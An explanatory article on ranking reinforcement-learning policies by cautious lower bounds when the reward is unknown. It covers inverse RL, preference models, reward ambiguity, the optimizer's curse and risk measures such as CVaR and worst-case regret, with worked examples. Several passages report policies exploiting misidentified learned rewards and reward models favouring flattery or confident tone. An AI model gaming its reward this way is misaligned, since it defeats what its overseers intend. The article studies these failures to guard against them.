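# Ranking policies by a lower bound when the true reward function is unknown

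## Comparing policies when nobody can write down the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each available action) to every situation the program can meet. Developers often end up with several policies for one task, because they saved snapshots during training or tried more than one algorithm, but they can deploy only one. If they have the reward function, the formula that scores what happens, choosing mostly means running each policy many times and comparing their average scores.

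For many tasks, nobody has a formula for the reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as an example. A driver balances many aims at once, and it may be hard to write down a reward that specifies the exact trade-off between them. Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. The hospital would want some assurance about the robot's policy before using it on a patient, but its main evidence of what counts as a good lift is the demonstrations.

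One approach is to learn a single reward function from demonstrations, or from people's preferences between examples of behaviour, and rank the policies by it. A more cautious approach keeps all the plausible reward functions that fit the data and gives each policy a score near the bottom of its results under them, so a policy scores well only if it does well under nearly all of them.

### States, rewards and returns

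A state describes the situation at one moment. In chess, the state is the position of the pieces, and the actions are the legal moves. For a mobile robot, Brown's other illustration, the state might consist of GPS coordinates and distances to nearby obstacles, and the actions are the torques on the wheels. The reward function, R, assigns a number to each state. Some reward functions are sparse, such as +1 for a won game, −1 for a lost one and 0 everywhere else. Others give a reward at every step, such as the negative of the robot's distance from its goal.

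The return is the sum of the rewards that a policy collects over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish. Many formulations discount later rewards: a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its face value, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its value. Chance usually enters through the policy, the environment or both, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. Comparisons therefore use the expected return:

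V(π, R) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy and s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states it passes through. The notation includes the reward function R because a policy's expected return is defined only for a given reward. The true reward, R*, is the one the demonstrator or user cares about, and whoever ranks the policies cannot see it. The policy being judged is called the evaluation policy. Brown and Niekum (2017) point out in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this policy can come from anywhere. A person may have tuned it by hand, or an algorithm may have trained it on a different task whose reward was known.

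### Inferring a reward from demonstrations and preferences

The simplest way to use a demonstration is to copy it. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to take the demonstrator's action in each state, which produces another policy but no measure for comparing it with the others. Inverse reinforcement learning provides that measure by inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

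Demonstrations do not determine a unique reward function. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, and multiplying any reward function by ten does not change which behaviour is best. Less trivial alternatives also fit the demonstrations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. More demonstrations of the same kind can rule out some reward functions, but they cannot single out one.

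Preferences are another kind of evidence. A person marks the better of two episodes, neither of which has to be good. A program can also generate the labels, either by ranking a learner's later attempts above its earlier ones or by adding random actions to a demonstration and ranking the noisier version lower.

To turn such labels into evidence about rewards, researchers commonly use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write τᵢ and τⱼ for two episodes and R(τ) for the return that a candidate reward function assigns to an episode. The model then gives the probability that the labeller prefers τⱼ:

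P(τⱼ preferred to τᵢ) = exp(βR(τⱼ)) / [ exp(βR(τᵢ)) + exp(βR(τⱼ)) ]

The parameter β represents confidence in the labels. At β = 0 the labeller is equally likely to pick either episode, and at large β the labeller almost always picks the one with the higher return.

If β = 1 and one candidate reward function assigns a return of 5 to the preferred episode and 3 to the other, the model gives the observed label a probability of e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), or about 0.88. A rival reward function that assigns 3 to the preferred episode and 4 to the other gives the same label a probability of about 0.27. The label therefore favours the first candidate by a factor of about 3.3 but does not rule out the rival. With many labelled pairs, one multiplies the probabilities. The formula uses only the difference between the two returns, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing, while doubling all the rewards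 has the same effect as doubling β.

### Linear rewards and expected feature counts

Comparing many policies under many reward functions would be slow if every combination needed its own test runs. A common assumption about the form of the reward removes most of that work. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the state:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

In Brown and Niekum's driving simulator, φ(s) has six entries, each 0 or 1. Five record the car's lane (three highway lanes and the off-road strip on either side), and the last records whether the car is in a collision. The weights w determine how these features trade off against each other, and nobody managed to write them down.

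The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the weights come out in front of the expected return:

V(π, R) = w·Φ(π), where Φ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The vector Φ(π) holds the policy's expected feature counts, which are the average amounts of each feature it accumulates over an episode. It describes what the policy does and doesn't depend on the reward. Once Φ(π) has been measured, the expected return under any new set of reward weights is the dot product of those weights with Φ(π).

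An invented example shows how the two parts interact. It ignores discounting and uses two features, steps in collision and steps off the road. One policy keeps to its lane and averages two steps in collision per episode and none off the road, so Φ = (2, 0). Another swerves onto the verge to avoid other cars, with Φ = (0, 10). With weights of (−0.9, −0.1), the lane-keeping policy has an expected return of −1.8 and the swerving policy −1.0, so the swerving policy ranks higher. With weights of (−0.8, −0.2), the returns are −1.6 and −2.0, and the order reverses. The two policies tie when a step in collision is exactly five times as bad as a step off the road. If demonstrations only narrow that ratio to between three and eight, for example, they do not determine which policy is better, even if we know Φ exactly for both.

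The same identity explains why imitation can succeed without identifying the reward. Abbeel and Ng showed that their algorithm's policy performs close to the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover it. If two policies have nearly the same feature counts, w·Φ is nearly the same for both under any weights of limited size. This argument doesn't apply to candidates that behave unlike the demonstrator, and a set of finished policies is likely to contain some.

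A linear reward can still be a nonlinear function of the state, since φ can be any function of the state, including the output of a neural network. The choice of features limits which rewards can be represented. If φ contains no information about pedestrians, the reward can't depend on them, whatever the weights.

### The formal problem

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, call the task high-confidence policy evaluation for imitation learning. The inputs are an environment with its reward function missing, an evaluation policy π, a set of demonstrations D, a tolerated error rate δ and a statistic that measures performance. With expected return as the statistic, the task is to compute from the demonstrations a number L(π, D) such that

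Pr( V(π, R*) ≥ L(π, D) ) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, the policy's true performance must reach the lower bound L with at least 95 per cent probability. Bayesian REX samples many reward functions that fit the demonstrations and preferences, then takes the 5th percentile of the policy's expected return across the sample, known in finance as value at risk.

L can satisfy the inequality without being useful. For example, minus one billion would satisfy it for most policies but wouldn't help anyone choose between them. A good bound must hold as often as claimed and be close to the true value, so Brown and Niekum measured both in their experiments.

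The number also needs a fixed scale. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the preferences unchanged but multiplies every expected return by ten, so L could take almost any size without a convention for scaling the weights. Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, while Brown and colleagues require the squares to sum to 1 in their Atari experiments. Under either convention, the bounds of two policies can be compared, but a bound of 7.9 can't be read as a game score.

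In an earlier version of the problem, Brown and Niekum look for an upper bound rather than a lower one. They bound policy loss, which is how far the evaluation policy's expected return under R* falls below that of the best possible policy. The hospital can use this bound to see how far its robot might fall short of the best achievable lift. If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations before anyone deploys it.

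### Three kinds of uncertainty

The probability in the formal statement represents uncertainty about the true reward. Two other kinds of uncertainty appear in the same calculations, and the three are easy to confuse.

Returns vary between episodes even when the reward is fully known. The lane-holding policy spends two steps in collision in every episode. A reckless policy might spend twenty such steps in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine. Both average two, so they have the same expected feature counts and the same expected return under every possible set of weights. Any lower bound on expected return over the plausible rewards must therefore give them the same score. Someone who minds an occasional disaster more than frequent minor collisions needs a different statistic. Brown distinguishes the two kinds of risk with the standard terms aleatoric, for risk that comes from chance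 in the world, and epistemic, for risk that comes from missing knowledge, here about the reward.

The feature counts are also estimates. Five recorded episodes of the reckless policy would contain no collisions with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, and an analyst would then record a collision count of zero. Choosing the weights cautiously doesn't correct this error, because every weight multiplies the same wrong count. In an Atari emulator, the analyst can easily run the policy again to collect more episodes. With a hospital robot, the only data available may be records of some other policy's behaviour, called off-policy data. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) warns that such data often carry limited information, so a single best estimate of a policy's performance can be far off in difficult cases.

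More demonstrations and preferences reduce uncertainty about the reward, and more runs of a policy reduce uncertainty about its feature counts. More data does not reduce the variation between episodes, which comes from the policy and its environment.

### When the rewards are on record

Researchers in a neighbouring field have worked on the off-policy difficulty for longer, with the great advantage that they can observe the rewards. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) start from logged episodes that list every state, action and reward, with each episode labelled with the known policy that produced it. From these they compute a lower bound on the expected return of a policy that nobody has run yet.

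They use importance sampling to estimate the new policy's expected return from episodes logged under the old one. For each episode, they divide the new policy's probability of choosing each recorded action by the old policy's, multiply these ratios together to get a weight, and scale the episode's return by that weight. The average of the scaled returns is an unbiased estimate, provided the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might. However, the weights can become enormous. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, the weight after twenty steps is more than a million.

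Thomas and colleagues show how extreme weights affect a lower bound, using 100,000 episodes of a simplified version of mountain car, a standard control exercise, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average weighted return was 0.191. The standard Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality gave a 95 per cent lower bound of −5,831,000, which is valid but useless because returns cannot fall below 0. Their own inequality, which cuts off the extreme weights, gave a bound of 0.154.

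They also applied the method to online advertising, where a click counts as a reward of 1 and no click counts as 0. A company in this setting wants a lower bound before it switches policies. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes the same family of methods as a way to inform a business manager about a recommendation system before deployment. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues more generally that a high predicted value is not enough without a lower bound at a stated confidence.

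Unlike the click data, the hospital robot's demonstrations contain no rewards, only states and perhaps actions, and the demonstrator's action probabilities are unknown. Importance sampling cannot be used here because it needs returns to reweight and those probabilities as the denominator of its ratios. Thomas and colleagues guard against an unlucky sample of episodes when the reward is known, whereas Brown and colleagues guard against a wrong belief about the reward. A project that can neither observe rewards nor run its candidate policies faces both problems, and solving one does not solve the other.

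### Ranking all the candidates and selecting one

The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that, in principle, anyone who can evaluate policies can select the best one. When the scores are imperfect, ranking all the policies and picking the best one become different tasks.

Brown and Niekum's driving experiment compares three finished policies using one demonstration, 100 steps of collision-free driving with random lane changes. Right-safe avoids collisions and prefers the right-hand lane. On-road stays on the highway but ignores other cars, and nasty stays on the highway and tries to hit them. The table gives two upper bounds on each policy's loss, where lower is better, averaged over 20 repetitions. One bound concentrates on rewards that are likely given the demonstration, while the other assumes the worst possible reward weights, however implausible.

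| Policy | Collisions | Intended rank | Loss bound, likely rewards | Loss bound, worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right-safe | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| on-road | 13.65 | 2 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| nasty | 42.75 | 3 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The bound over likely rewards reproduces the intended order. The worst-case bound ranks the only collision-free policy last, because that policy tends to stay in one lane and so its feature counts differ from the demonstration's. Anyone who followed the worst-case bound would deploy a car that hits others. The result is encouraging but limited, because the intended order is the experimenters' own judgement and a random ordering of three policies would match it one time in six.

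A score can rank most pairs of policies correctly and still select the worst policy. Suppose a score orders ten policies perfectly but gives the top rank to an eleventh that is worse than all of them. It still orders 45 of the 55 pairs correctly. Reported agreement between predicted and true scores is little evidence that a score avoids this failure unless the test set includes policies that could score well despite being bad.

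The formal guarantee applies to each policy separately and does not cover how the policies rank. Two policies with lower bounds of 5 and 3 may have true expected returns of 6 and 9, in which case both bounds hold but the policy with the higher bound is worse. If three policies each have a 95 per cent guarantee, the chance that all three bounds hold together could be as low as 85 per cent. Choosing a policy with a high lower bound gives some protection against deploying a terrible one, but may mean passing over the best one.

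## Why a single learned reward can put policies in the wrong order

Researchers call a single learned reward a point estimate when they treat it as the true reward. It gives each policy one expected return but doesn't show how much that return would change under another reward that fits the data equally well.

In an invented game, a player shoots at targets until the episode ends, and the reward depends on targets hit and steps survived. One demonstration hit 6 targets in 70 steps, another hit 2 in 30, and a person prefers the first. Three candidate rewards all give 1 point per target but differ in what they give for each step survived: 0.1, 0 or −0.02. Under these rewards, the preferred demonstration leads by 8, 4 and 3.2 points. With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the person's label a probability of 0.9997, 0.98 and 0.96 respectively. This one label barely distinguishes the three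 rewards, so we can treat them as equally likely.

| Policy | Targets hit | Steps survived | Return at 0.1 per step | Return at 0 per step | Return at −0.02 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| play | 10 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| long play | 15 | 900 | 105 | 15 | −3 |
| idle | 0 | 1000 | 100 | 0 | −20 |

Suppose that survival is worth nothing, so the right order is long play, play, idle. The reward with 0.1 per step scores idle five times as high as play. The reward with −0.02 per step ranks play first and long play second, with a negative score. A developer who keeps only the reward that fits best will keep the one with 0.1, because it gives the label a slightly higher probability.

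### Many rewards fit the same data

More data would help, but how much depends on the kind of data. Cao and colleagues studied a demonstrator that takes every action with some probability and better actions more often. They proved that one can assign any value to each state and still find a reward that produces exactly the observed behaviour. For example, with 100 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 unknowns, but the demonstrator's policy supplies only 300 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves 100 numbers free.

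This particular ambiguity doesn't change how policies rank in the same environment. Any two rewards in the family differ at each step by g(s) − γg(s′), where g is some function of the state and s′ is the next state. When these differences are discounted and summed over an episode, all the terms cancel except g(s₀), the term for the starting state. All policies share the same distribution of starting states, so switching from one reward to the other shifts their expected returns by the same amount.

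Demonstrations from someone who always takes the best action leave the reward ambiguous in a more damaging way. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to the reward various kinds of data cannot detect, even in unlimited quantity. Optimal behaviour shows which actions are best but reveals little about how the others compare. Suppose a driver always takes route A. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for routes A, B and C explain the choice, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5. Either set of rewards works for training a new driver, but the demonstrations don't show whether a finished policy that takes B is better than one that takes C.

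Comparisons between episodes can reveal more. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited noisy comparisons between fragments of any length would determine the reward of every possible transition. The noise helps because how often the labeller errs on a pair shows how far apart the two returns are, whereas perfect labels show only which is higher. The result requires unlimited data and errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Brown and colleagues had 12 demonstrations per Atari game, which make 66 pairs. Skalse and colleagues also left open what happens when the fragments have a minimum or maximum length, and how much ambiguity there is in the order of all policies, which a ranking has to get right.

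As with the lane-keeping and swerving policies, the order of the play and idle policies depends on the ratio of two weights. Play hits 10 more targets and idle survives 900 more steps, so idle ranks higher if a step is worth more than 1/90 of a target. The label in the game requires only that a step be worth more than −0.1, so it doesn't determine which policy ranks higher.

### A small reward for every step

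The per-step reward deserves separate attention because preferences constrain it so poorly. Take any reward R and add a constant c at every step. If T(τ) is the number of steps in episode τ, the new return is R(τ) + cT(τ), and the comparison of two episodes becomes

[R(τⱼ) + cT(τⱼ)] − [R(τᵢ) + cT(τᵢ)] = R(τⱼ) − R(τᵢ) + c[T(τⱼ) − T(τᵢ)]

The constant therefore changes the comparison by c times the difference in length. If both episodes have the same length, the constant cancels and the label carries no information about c. If the preferred episode is longer, the label only limits c from below. In the game, the preferred demonstration has the higher total reward whenever 4 + 40c is positive, and the label becomes more probable as c increases.

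An upper limit on c can only come from a long episode that someone marked as worse. Suppose the person also sees an episode with 2 targets in 300 steps and prefers the one with 6 targets in 70. This new label makes values of c below about 0.017 more likely and 0.1 very improbable. But 0.017 is above 1/90, or about 0.011, so a reward could agree with both labels and still rank idle above play.

The constant c would do no harm in a task that never ends, because it would add the same amount, c/(1 − γ), to every policy's discounted return. It matters when behaviour affects how long an episode lasts, as it does in most Atari games. Brown and colleagues noticed that their better policies also survived longer. They reasoned that a small positive reward per step could make long, useless play look good, and they tested this with a policy that does nothing.

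### Features that went together in the demonstrations

Survival is one case of a wider problem called causal confusion, in which the learned reward gives credit to something that merely accompanied good behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem in preference learning. It covers three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm.

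Each task had a known true reward. Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on that reward, mixed random actions into its play to produce worse episodes, and labelled 52,326 pairs of episodes according to the true reward. They fitted a neural network to these labels as the learned reward and checked it on 1,770 pairs from other episodes. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and averaged the results over three runs. Each pair of figures below gives the policy trained on the learned reward first.

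| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Return under learned reward | Return under true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

Each row compares two policies, and the learned reward ranks all three pairs in the wrong order. This is a hard test, because one policy in each pair was trained for a million steps to score highly under that same reward. Policies trained some other way would probably be easier to rank, but a developer who has trained any policy on the learned reward will have the harder kind among the candidates.

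The feeding robot shows how the error arises. In nearly all the episodes in the data, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the signed gap between spoon and mouth was correlated with the distance between them. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed gap keeps falling while the distance grows. The learned reward followed the signed gap, and the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, high joint speeds were slightly correlated with high reward in the data, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

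Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't fix the feeding policy, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. Hiding relevant information was worse. In another feeding experiment, success fell from 97 to 4 per cent when the reward model could not observe the food, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling its contents. Accuracy on held-out pairs was of little use for detecting these failures. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the labels, some reward models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5 per cent.

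Later experiments reproduce the failure under tighter control. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training. They then swapped the colours, and a standard reward model working from images dropped from 100 per cent to 5 per cent accuracy on the pulling task. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the model had learned colour and was ranking nearly every pair backwards. In a version with two tasks and no images, increasing the labels per task from 200 to 2,000 barely helped the baselines. Giving the model a stated reason with each label ("the cube is larger") helped much more, at least when the reasons were written by a program and always correct.

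One can also look for comparisons that separate the features. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid worlds in which an agent carries a glass of water. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops, so in successful episodes the water is still when the agent reaches the goal. They keep a distribution over reward models and query the comparison expected to reduce uncertainty most. On a task with lava to avoid, the average return over five runs rose from 8.7 to 17.7, and the standard deviation fell from 12.8 to 2.0, because fewer runs learned the wrong goal. Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence for an improvement is not particularly strong.

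Reward models for language models have similar biases. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are over-represented among preferred answers in the training data, and correcting only for length can shift optimisation towards flattery or a confident tone.

### States that the data never covered

In the feeding task, the data contained few or no episodes with the spoon behind the patient's head, so the learned reward there was an extrapolation that no label had tested. Skalse and colleagues show formally that when demonstrations come from an optimal policy, the reward in states the demonstrator never visits can take almost any value, provided that going there doesn't become better than what the demonstrator did. The learned reward can therefore rank two candidate policies in either order if both spend their time in such states.

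A small error in a learned reward can greatly change the estimated return of a policy far from the data, even when the data includes every feature. In the shooting game, an error of 0.05 in the per-step reward changes the return of the 70-step demonstration by 3.5 points and that of the idle policy by 50. The weight is tested only against labels for short episodes, but it is then used to rank a policy whose episode is 14 times as long.

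Ranking also needs wider coverage than training does. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, review learning from a fixed set of records that include the rewards. Records that cover what a single optimal policy does can be enough to learn one good policy, but evaluating many different policies at once requires records that cover every action in every state that any policy can reach. Demonstrations of good behaviour come closer to meeting the first requirement than the second.

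Tien and colleagues found that rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from clean labels on the states used for reward learning, but further from it on the states that the trained policies visited. As a remedy, they tried one penalty for leaving the familiar states during training, but performance got worse because the policy found ways to exploit the penalty too.

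### Choosing the highest estimate

Even a reward model with no systematic bias tends to overestimate the policy it ranks highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this effect for decisions in general. Their simplest example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly 0. An analyst estimates each with an independent, unbiased error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average shortfall is 1.54. The shortfall shrinks as the true values move apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced some faulty simulation results and found the same pattern.

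If all the errors are the same size, the policy with the highest estimate is still the best guess, even if that estimate is too high. The choice goes wrong when some policies have much larger errors than others. Suppose a good policy is worth 1 and its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1, while a useless policy is worth 0 and its estimate has a standard deviation of 3. The useless policy gets the higher estimate about 37 per cent of the time. With ten such useless policies and independent errors, at least one gets a higher estimate than the good policy about 99 per cent of the time.

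Candidates scored with one learned reward are in a similar position, except that their errors are not independent. If the learned weights are off by a vector e, the estimated return of policy π is off by e·Φ(π). This error is likely to be largest for policies that accumulate a lot of a feature whose weight the data left uncertain, and those policies rank near the top whenever the error is in their favour. Training on the learned reward makes this worse because it in effect searches a huge pool of policies for the highest estimate.

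Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge before comparing them. This pulls less reliable estimates more strongly toward the prior. The natural counterpart for policies is to keep all the plausible rewards and average over them.

### Averaging over the posterior

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, object that deep inverse reinforcement learning typically returns a point estimate, which rules out any rigorous analysis of uncertainty. They draw many rewards from the posterior instead, the probability distribution over rewards given the data. But if one then ranks policies by their average return over those draws, the result is a point-estimate ranking again. Let w₁, …, w_N be the sampled weights. With a linear reward, the average return of policy π is

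(1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ·Φ(π) = [(1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ]·Φ(π) = w̄·Φ(π)

The feature counts Φ(π) are the same in every term, so they factor out of the sum and leave w̄, the average of the weights. The right-hand side is the policy's return under a single reward function, the mean reward. The equality holds for every policy, so ranking policies by average return gives the same order as ranking them by return under the mean reward.

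The reward doesn't have to be linear in the features, because a return is a sum of rewards and one can average the rewards state by state. The average of weight vectors of length 1 is usually shorter than 1, but this shrinks all the scores by the same factor and so keeps their order.

In the shooting game, the mean reward gives 1 point per target and (0.1 + 0 − 0.02)/3, or about 0.027, per step.

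| Policy | Average return over the three rewards | Rank by average | Return if steps are worth 0 | True rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long play | 39.0 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| idle | 26.7 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| play | 12.7 | 3 | 10 | 2 |

Ranking by the average puts the best policy first, but it places a policy that never hits a target above one that hits ten. An idle policy that lasted 1,500 steps would average 40 and rank above even the best policy.

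There is still a reasonable argument for ranking by the average. If the three rewards are equally likely and the user cares only about expected return, idle is a better choice than play, because it loses by 10 and 28 points under two of the rewards but wins by 80 under the third. A correct posterior also removes the optimizer's curse, since the winner's average score is then an unbiased estimate of its value.

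The argument depends heavily on the posterior being correct, and here the only support for idle comes from a reward that remained plausible because nobody had labelled a long, bad episode. The average also hides the spread in returns that would warn of the risk. Play earns between 8 and 20 points whichever reward is true, while idle earns anything from −20 to 100. Only a score taken from the low end of each policy's returns shows this difference.

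## Lower bounds and other cautious scores

A cautious score combines a policy's returns under many plausible reward functions into one number that emphasises the low returns. Researchers have proposed several such scores, which rank the three policies in the shooting game differently.

### The worst case

The simplest rule takes a set of rewards and scores each policy by its lowest expected return over the set:

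worst(π) = min over R of V(π, R)

In the shooting game, this gives 8 for play, −3 for long play and −20 for idle. Play ranks first, and long play, the best policy, ranks second because one of the three reward functions penalizes its 900 steps.

The rule uses no probabilities, so it gives a far-fetched reward the same weight as a likely one. It also ignores what a policy earns under the other rewards. For example, the ranking doesn't reflect long play's lead over play of 85 points under one reward and 5 under another.

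Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, used the worst case to train a policy. They describe training as a game in which the apprentice picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward weights that make this policy look worst next to the expert. The apprentice tries to maximise

min over w of [ w·Φ(π) − w·Φ(expert) ]

The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1, so the designer has to know in advance whether each feature is good or bad. The expression is linear in w, so the opponent's best choice is to put all the weight on the feature where the apprentice trails the expert most. Similarly, the worst-case bound in Brown and Niekum's driving test is computed with all the weight on the feature whose count differs most from the demonstration's.

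Syed and Schapire prove that the apprentice can do at least as well as the expert under every allowed reward. For any fixed reward weights, some policy matches the expert. By von Neumann's minmax theorem, a single random mixture of policies can then do at least as well as the expert under all allowed weights. The proof assumes the apprentice can build any policy, so it doesn't cover ranking a short list of finished policies, each of which may do worse than the expert under some allowed reward.

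### Quantiles and tail averages

A posterior gives each reward a probability, so one can set aside the least likely bad cases. The δ-quantile, or value at risk, is

VaR_δ(π) = the smallest v such that Pr( V(π, R) ≤ v ) ≥ δ

where R is drawn from the posterior. With δ = 0.05, this is the 5th percentile, the lower bound that Bayesian REX uses. Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, proposed a percentile criterion as a trade-off between optimism and pessimism when a model's parameters are uncertain. The labels vary between papers. Some authors write 0.95-VaR for what others call 0.05-VaR, and Brown and Niekum apply the quantile to losses, where the bad end is at the top.

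With only three equally likely rewards, the 5th percentile is the worst case. At δ = 0.5 the quantile is the middle return, which is 15 for long play, 10 for play and 0 for idle. This ranks the policies correctly, but only because the true reward happens to lie between the other two.

A quantile doesn't depend on how bad the returns below it are. Suppose we draw 100 reward functions from the posterior, and two policies each return 10 under 96 of them. Under the other four, the first policy returns 9 and the second returns −1,000. Both policies have a 5th percentile of 10.

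Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction δ of the rewards. At δ = 0.05, it gives the first policy 9.2 and the second −798. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, build their method, BROIL, on this score. They compute it with a formula that also works when δ cuts through the middle of a sample:

CVaR_δ(π) = max over σ of { σ − (1/δ)·E[ max(0, σ − V(π, R)) ] }

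Here σ is a trial threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which returns fall short of it. For play in the shooting game with δ = 0.5, the best threshold is the middle return, 10. Only the return of 8 falls short, by 2, so the average shortfall is 2/3 and the score is 10 − 2 × 2/3, or about 8.7. The same calculation gives 3 for long play and −13.3 for idle. As δ approaches 1, CVaR approaches the plain average, and long play scores higher than play once δ exceeds about 0.69.

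The BROIL paper lists other objections to value at risk, including that finding the policy with the best quantile is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. This matters for training, but much less for ranking, since comparing ten finished policies on a sample of rewards only requires sorting ten lists of returns.

Another objection is that value at risk is not a coherent risk measure. For example, it can score a hedged policy worse than the policies it combines. Suppose two policies each return 10 under 96 of the 100 rewards and −1,000 under the other four, and no reward is bad for both. Both have a 5th percentile of 10. A third policy follows one of the two, chosen by a coin toss at the start of each episode. Its expected return is −495 under eight rewards, so its 5th percentile is −495, even though its worst case is about half as bad. CVaR ranks the third policy higher,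 giving it −495 and the other two −798.

CVaR's drawback is that it relies on the part of the posterior that people know least about. At δ = 0.05, five rewards out of 100 determine the score, so one extreme draw can change it substantially.

### Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation

Another common score subtracts k standard deviations from the average return:

score(π) = mean of V(π, R) − k × standard deviation of V(π, R)

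With k = 1, play scores about 7.4, long play −8.2 and idle −25.8, the same order as in the worst case.

Subtracting the standard deviation from the average penalizes returns above the average as well as those below it. Suppose one policy returns 8 under all three rewards, while another returns 8, 8 and 38. The second is never worse, but its average is 18 and its standard deviation is 14.1, so it scores 3.9 while the first scores 8. CVaR avoids this problem because raising some of a policy's returns never lowers its CVaR. Wan, Li and Wu (2026) call this property monotonicity in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*.

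Wan and colleagues use CVaR and mean-variance scores to account for a different kind of risk, the variation in outcomes when the rewards are recorded. They then put a lower confidence bound on the score because they have to estimate it from limited data.

### Worst-case regret

Regret is how much less a policy earns than the best available policy under the same reward. The worst-case regret is the largest such gap over the set of rewards:

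regret(π, R) = max over π′ of V(π′, R) − V(π, R)

worst regret(π) = max over R of regret(π, R)

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) takes the best policy π′ from all the policies the environment allows, which requires solving the task again for each reward. With a fixed list of candidates, π′ can instead be the best policy on the list, much as *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines regret over a given set of decisions.

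In the shooting game, the best returns under the three rewards are 105, 15 and 8. Play falls short of them by 85, 5 and 0, long play by 0, 0 and 11, and idle by 5, 15 and 28. The worst-case regret is therefore 85 for play, 11 for long play and 28 for idle.

| Score | play | long play | idle | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average return | 12.7 | 39.0 | 26.7 | long play, idle, play |
| worst case (also VaR and CVaR at 5%) | 8 | −3 | −20 | play, long play, idle |
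| mean minus one standard deviation | 7.4 | −8.2 | −25.8 | play, long play, idle |
| worst-case regret (lower is better) | 85 | 11 | 28 | long play, idle, play |
| true return | 10 | 15 | 0 | long play, play, idle |

None of the four scores gives the true order. Worst-case regret puts the right policy first, and no other candidate beats that policy by more than 11 points under any of the three rewards. But like the average, worst-case regret ranks idle above play, because play scores far below the best candidate if survival is valuable.

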